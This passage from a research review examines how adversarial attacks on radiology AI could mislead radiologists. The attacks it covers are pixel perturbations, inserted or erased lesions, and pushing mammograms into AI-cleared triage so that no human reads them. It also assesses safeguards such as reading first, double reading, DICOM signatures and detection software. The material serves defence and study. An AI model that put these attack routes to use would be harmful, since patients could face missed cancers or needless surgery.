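An attacker could make an AI's errors harder for a radiologist to catch than ordinary ones. The attacker could choose a patient whose cancer is faint enough to make a radiologist hesitate, and could make the AI wrongly report that nothing is there, the kind of error that Taib and colleagues' experienced readers handled badly. The AI could also stay accurate on every other patient. In these experiments, the advice was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, 12 of 90 radiographs and 28 of 60 screening cases, often enough to make an alert reader wary. Radiologists would probably trust a tool more if it had been right for months before it failed.

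The laboratory figures may also exaggerate deference to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying Dratsch and colleagues' percentages to clinical practice, because the system was simulated and had a high error rate. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they follow a suggestion. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists had only a frontal view and no patient history, so they had less information than usual to judge the AI's opinion. The healthy patients' radiographs must also have looked suspicious, since the radiologists sent half of those patients for CT without any AI. Wrong advice sways radiologists more easily on images like these than it would on an image of a large spiky mass, although an attacker could avoid patients with such masses.

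One study found that readers were more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a human gave the first opinion on a mammogram and a human gave the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it flagged more healthy women. If most of the AI's errors were false alarms, the second readers' scepticism would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a cancer the AI missed.

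So the experiments make it likely that a pixel perturbation would do more harm when the radiologist can see the AI's answer, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for real attacks. They are less relevant to lesion insertion and removal, where the image misleads the radiologist whether or not she trusts the AI. In those cases, the AI's answer mainly makes her more confident. If she sees an inserted nodule and the AI has marked it too, this looks like independent confirmation, although both opinions are based on the same forged patch.

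### Reading first, and other ways to reduce deference

The obvious remedy is for the radiologist to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection against anchoring, the influence of an early answer on later judgement.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it.

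The AI gave each finding a confidence score and displayed a red triangle if the score reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over. Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's answers reported 25% and 40%. Findings just below and just above the threshold should look much alike, so the larger jump in the first group suggests that the triangle influenced them. An attacker might therefore change what a radiologist reports by using a perturbation that nudges a score across the threshold.

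Reading first had a smaller effect on accuracy. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, these were the results:

| | AI's answer visible from the start | Own reading first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The four-point gain when the AI was wrong is no larger than the uncertainty in the figures. The AI's flags had little extra influence on how radiologists judged findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because they examined those more carefully. Reading first added no noticeable time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

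The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They revised 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This independence is useful against a pixel perturbation. But the radiologists also rejected some correct advice, and Fogliato and colleagues found that they rated the AI as less useful, which might lead a department to abandon the arrangement.

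Readers who respond to the AI after their own reading may do so without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Those who then changed a category often did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly cited greater trust in the AI.

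The other remedies have weaker support. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas (20.7% against 33.0%), even though no box marked these cancers. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same radiographs for the fourth time. Telling the radiologists that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file reduced unnecessary CT referrals from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference of about two readings in 40. The researchers suspect that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI on the record. In the RSNA release, Dratsch proposes displaying the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment tested none of these.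 *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that, in a diagnostic task with invented diseases and tissue samples, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

None of these measures restores the evidence in an image with an inserted or removed lesion. A radiologist who reads first will find the fake nodule, and the AI will then flag it too. Reading first might do harm in the few cases where an edit misleads only the radiologist. The AI still reported cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules Mirsky and colleagues had removed. A radiologist who had already recorded a clear scan would have to reconsider because the AI had marked lung that looked healthy to her, and Fogliato and colleagues' participants seldom changed their minds even when the X-ray was genuine.

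## What other checks in clinical practice add

The radiologists in most of these experiments had little information besides the images. In clinical practice they can also look up earlier scans and clinical notes, ask a colleague, or order another scan or a biopsy. These checks help against a manipulated image mainly when they add evidence that the attacker has not altered.

### Earlier scans, other views and clinical notes

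Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to notice when an attacker replaces an image with an entirely different one, because the new image won't match the patient's earlier scans or medical history. If a woman's notes record surgery on her left breast, for example, a mammogram with no trace of it would look suspicious. A local edit is harder to catch this way, since the rest of the image still shows the right patient.

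Earlier scans can reveal that a lesion was erased from a new scan only if they showed the lesion themselves. A radiologist monitoring a known nodule will question its disappearance. But screening is meant to find new cancers, and if a cancer developed after the last scan, both the earlier scan and the forged one show healthy tissue, so comparing them would only reassure the radiologist.

A clean earlier scan also doesn't rule out an inserted lesion, because the lesion could pass as new, although its size may make that implausible. The nodules that Mirsky and colleagues inserted averaged 14.4 mm across. Suppose a scan a year earlier would have shown any nodule larger than 4 mm. To grow from 4 to 14.4 mm since then, a nodule would have to increase about 47-fold in volume, doubling every 66 days. Most lung cancers grow more slowly, so the radiologist might suspect an infection and order another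 scan a few weeks later, which would show no nodule.

Radiologists can't compare a scan with earlier ones if it is the patient's first, or if the earlier scans are at another hospital and nobody can retrieve them. If the attacker has altered the stored scans too, the radiologist compares one altered scan with another.

In mammography, the second view of each breast provides a further check. The Zurich and Pittsburgh readers judged single images, so neither experiment shows whether radiologists would notice an inconsistency between two views. If a mass appears in only one view, a radiologist may put it down to overlapping tissue. That would protect a healthy woman if an attacker had inserted a mass into one image, but it could harm a woman whose cancer had been erased from one view, because the radiologist might dismiss the real mass in the other. A CT scan offers no equivalent check, since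 software computes the other viewing angles from the same altered slices.

Clinical notes can conflict with an image from which a lesion has been removed if the patient has symptoms, such as a lump she can feel. Screening programmes mostly examine people without symptoms, so notes seldom help there. To detect inserted lesions, the doctors who advised Chen and colleagues recommended checking whether a lesion has the expected effects on its surroundings, such as swelling, and whether the disease could have developed in the way the image suggests. A small early cancer may have no such effects, so their absence is only weak evidence of tampering.

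These checks matter less against a pixel perturbation, because the lesion is still visible. They could help in borderline cases, where growth since the last scan might persuade a radiologist to overrule a falsely low AI score.

### A second reader of the same file

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as standard in most organised European screening programmes. The practice works well against oversights. If each reader overlooks 10 of 100 visible cancers and their errors are unrelated, the second reader finds 9 of the 10 that the first one missed.

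When a cancer has been erased, both readers see the same healthy-looking tissue. Even the best two radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study together found at most 7 of the 30 removed cancers. An unaltered repeat scan would have shown a nodule at least a centimetre across in each of these patients.

A consensus conference has the same limitation. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the conference meets only if at least one reader finds the examination suspicious, so it never sees an examination with a mass removed if neither reader suspects anything. An inserted mass would probably reach the conference, where the participants would find it convincing and recall the woman. Independent evidence comes after the recall, from an ultrasound scan, further X-ray views or an MRI.

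A second reader may still notice a flaw that the first missed, since radiologists differ so much in how many fakes they recognise. If the second reader does not see the AI's answer, a pixel perturbation cannot sway her through automation bias.

### An inserted and a removed cancer, followed to the outcome

Suppose an attacker adds a 14 mm nodule to a healthy man's chest CT. The radiologist reports it, as Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists nearly always did before they were warned about the manipulation. Those radiologists thought that a third of the inserted nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. If the man has another scan, it will not show the nodule. If his doctors go straight to a biopsy, they will usually guide the needle with new images, which will not show it either. In the worst case, a surgeon removes part of his lung and the pathologist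 finds no cancer in it.

A follow-up scan would probably expose the false diagnosis, unless the attacker alters that scan too. In that case, a biopsy would be the main safeguard, because it tests tissue rather than an image. If the biopsy is negative, doctors might still think the needle missed the nodule and repeat the procedure.

Doctors can correct the diagnosis without discovering the attack. The man's doctors may well conclude that he had an infection that cleared up. An inserted mass on a mammogram would raise just as little suspicion, because most women recalled after screening don't have cancer. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial in which standard double reading led to the recall of 48 women in every 1,000 and found about 6 cancers, so roughly seven out of eight recalled women did not have cancer. Mirsky and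 colleagues add that an attacker who only wants to frighten someone, such as a political candidate, may succeed before any test corrects the diagnosis.

Suppose an attacker erases a 12 mm cancer from a woman's screening mammogram. The radiologists find nothing to investigate, so nobody orders another image or a biopsy, and she gets a letter saying that her result is normal. In the UK, her next screening invitation comes three years later, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. If the tumour's volume doubles every 200 days, a rate chosen for illustration, the tumour will be about 42 mm across by then.

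She would probably notice a lump before that. Her doctors would record an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds. Anyone who reviewed the stored mammogram would see healthy tissue and conclude that the cancer had not been visible at the time.

Insertions misled the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study more often than removals did, but ordinary care would correct most of the errors that insertions cause, because reporting an inserted finding leads to tests that disprove it. If a removal misleads the radiologist, the investigation stops, and the next independent evidence may be the patient's symptoms.

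### When the AI decides who looks

Some screening workflows now use the AI's score to reduce the number of human readings. The table shows the share of examinations that lose one or all of their human readers. The shares for MASAI and for replacing a reader are calculated from the published totals.

| Workflow | Human readings | Examinations that lose a human look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI, Sweden: one reader for low-risk mammograms, two for high-risk | Down 44% | At least 84% lose one of two readers |
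| AI replaces one of two mammogram readers | Down 46% | About 93% lose one of two readers |
| Spanish trial: nobody reads low-risk mammograms, two readers for the rest | Down 64% | About two-thirds lose both readers |
| Lung CT in Stockholm, if nobody read the scans that the AI cleared | Down about 49% | About half lose every reader |

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without in MASAI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 105,915 women, split evenly between the two groups. The AI group therefore had about 1.16 readings per examination. Since each examination had at least one reading, at most 16% had a second reading.

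In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the number of readings before arbitration fell from 249,916 to 133,943 when AI replaced one reader. Arbitration is a further human reading that settles disagreements. This design keeps a useful check against pixel perturbations, because the case can go to arbitration if the remaining reader sees a mass and the AI reports nothing. The arbitrators would have little reason to suspect an attack, though, because such disagreements would look routine. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 11.6% of examinations went to arbitration when AI was the second reader.

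The Spanish workflow loses this check for every mammogram that the AI scores as low-risk. An attacker who lowered the score of a mammogram with an obvious cancer could keep any radiologist from seeing it. Taib and colleagues' readers caught a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, even when influenced by its wrong answer, but with no reader, none would be caught. Losing the check matters less for a well-erased cancer, which radiologists would probably have missed anyway. An inserted mass would usually raise the score, so two radiologists would still read the mammogram.

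The workflow can perform well in normal use. Allegretto reports that cancer detection in the Spanish trial rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the trial measured ordinary errors, and an attacker would deliberately produce the error that the workflow is least able to catch. Having radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms would help against a large attack. If someone had altered 100 of them, there would be a 99% chance that a radiologist would read at least one. This check would do little for a single targeted patient, whose mammogram would have a 5% chance of being read.

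RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* describes a scenario in which the AI alone clears low-risk women and recalls high-risk ones, and humans read only the examinations in between. A woman could then be recalled because of an inserted mass without any radiologist having looked at her mammogram, although the tests after the recall would probably still correct the mistake.

For lung screening, the potential saving in the table comes from *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, where the AI correctly classified 489 of 990 scans as negative. Radiologists don't yet seem to be giving AI that much of their work. In the survey in *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, about two-thirds of respondents used automated nodule assessment, but only a third of those who answered the workload question said AI had reduced their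 workload. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but finds no evidence for replacing radiologists altogether.

### A digital signature made at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal even an invisible change to an image. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a place for one, and its *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) sets out how to create it. The scanner first runs the image data through a hash function, which turns them into a short code. Changing a single pixel from 120 to 121 would produce a completely different code. The scanner then encrypts the code with a private key, a number that nobody else should have, and stores the result in the file.

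To verify the signature, the radiologist's viewing software recovers the original code with the matching public key and compares it with a new code computed from the received image. LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains that the two codes are extremely unlikely to match if any of the signed data have changed. An attacker can compute a new code for an altered image but cannot sign it without the private key.

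An unsigned hash gives weaker protection than a signed one. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) suggests that an image archive could compute each file's hash on arrival and store it in a database. The stored hash would reveal later changes to the file, but an attacker who can also edit the database can replace the hash.

The scanner's signature proves that the pixels have not changed since it signed them. DICOM also lets the technician or physician who approves an image add a signature, which, according to the standard, can verify that the pixels are the same ones that person saw. Tordjman and colleagues recommend automatically attaching signatures linked to the technologist when the image is taken, according to RSNA. Neither signature proves that the image is a true picture of the patient, because an image altered before the scanner signs it will still have a valid signature.

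| What happened to the image | Radiologist reading it | Software verifying the signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel perturbation after signing | Rarely notices it, but usually still sees the lesion | Reports a change |
| Lesion removed after signing | Rarely notices, and usually misses the cancer | Reports a change |
| Lesion inserted or removed before signing | Same difficulty as after signing | Reports no change |
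| Genuine image filed under another patient's name | May notice from earlier scans or notes | Reports a change only if the signature covers the patient's details |
| Harmless change, such as compression that alters pixel values | Sees nothing wrong | Reports a change |

Signatures can also cause false alarms, as the last row shows. A hospital can trace these to a particular program and fix it, whereas a radiologist's false alarms come from normal variation in anatomy. Even when the software correctly reports a change, the patient needs an untouched copy of the scan or a new one.

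The bigger problem is that hospitals may not use signatures. The 2024 edition of the DICOM document does not require equipment that supports scanner signatures to add them. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues called signing at the scanner the best way to detect their attack. They noted that some suppliers of PACS, the systems that store scans and deliver them to radiologists, offered signatures, but said they had never seen a PACS that used them. For signatures to work, the viewing software must verify them and treat a missing one as a warning, because an attacker could delete the signature. Treating missing signatures this way is difficult while many genuine images, including those from other hospitals, arrive unsigned.

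### Watermarks and detection software

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels, and tampering with the image damages it. Unlike a signature, it can show which part of the image has changed. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, possibly because they add noise that could interfere with diagnosis. Newer methods try to avoid this interference by letting the recipient restore the original image exactly. One of them, *VeriOrigin* (2026), was less accurate than a competing method at locating edits in MRI scans.

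Detection software needs no preparation at the scanner, because it looks for traces that a generative model leaves behind. Solaiyappan and Wen found that such software can do very well on the type of edit it was trained on. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on lung CT scans with added or removed nodules. They trained each detector on edits from one generative model and tested it on edits from three others. The best of 14 existing methods averaged an AUC of 0.83, and their new method reached 0.92.

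The AUC of 0.83 is the more independent result, since Pontorno and colleagues did not design that detector. It corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.3, similar to what radiologists achieved on fully generated X-rays. Edited CT scans are probably harder. Sobieski and colleagues' radiologists could barely tell lung with a nodule removed from healthy lung, so software may already be better than people at this task. But all the scans came from one public collection, and Pontorno and colleagues say their method still needs testing on scans from other hospitals and scanners. Where fakes are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.
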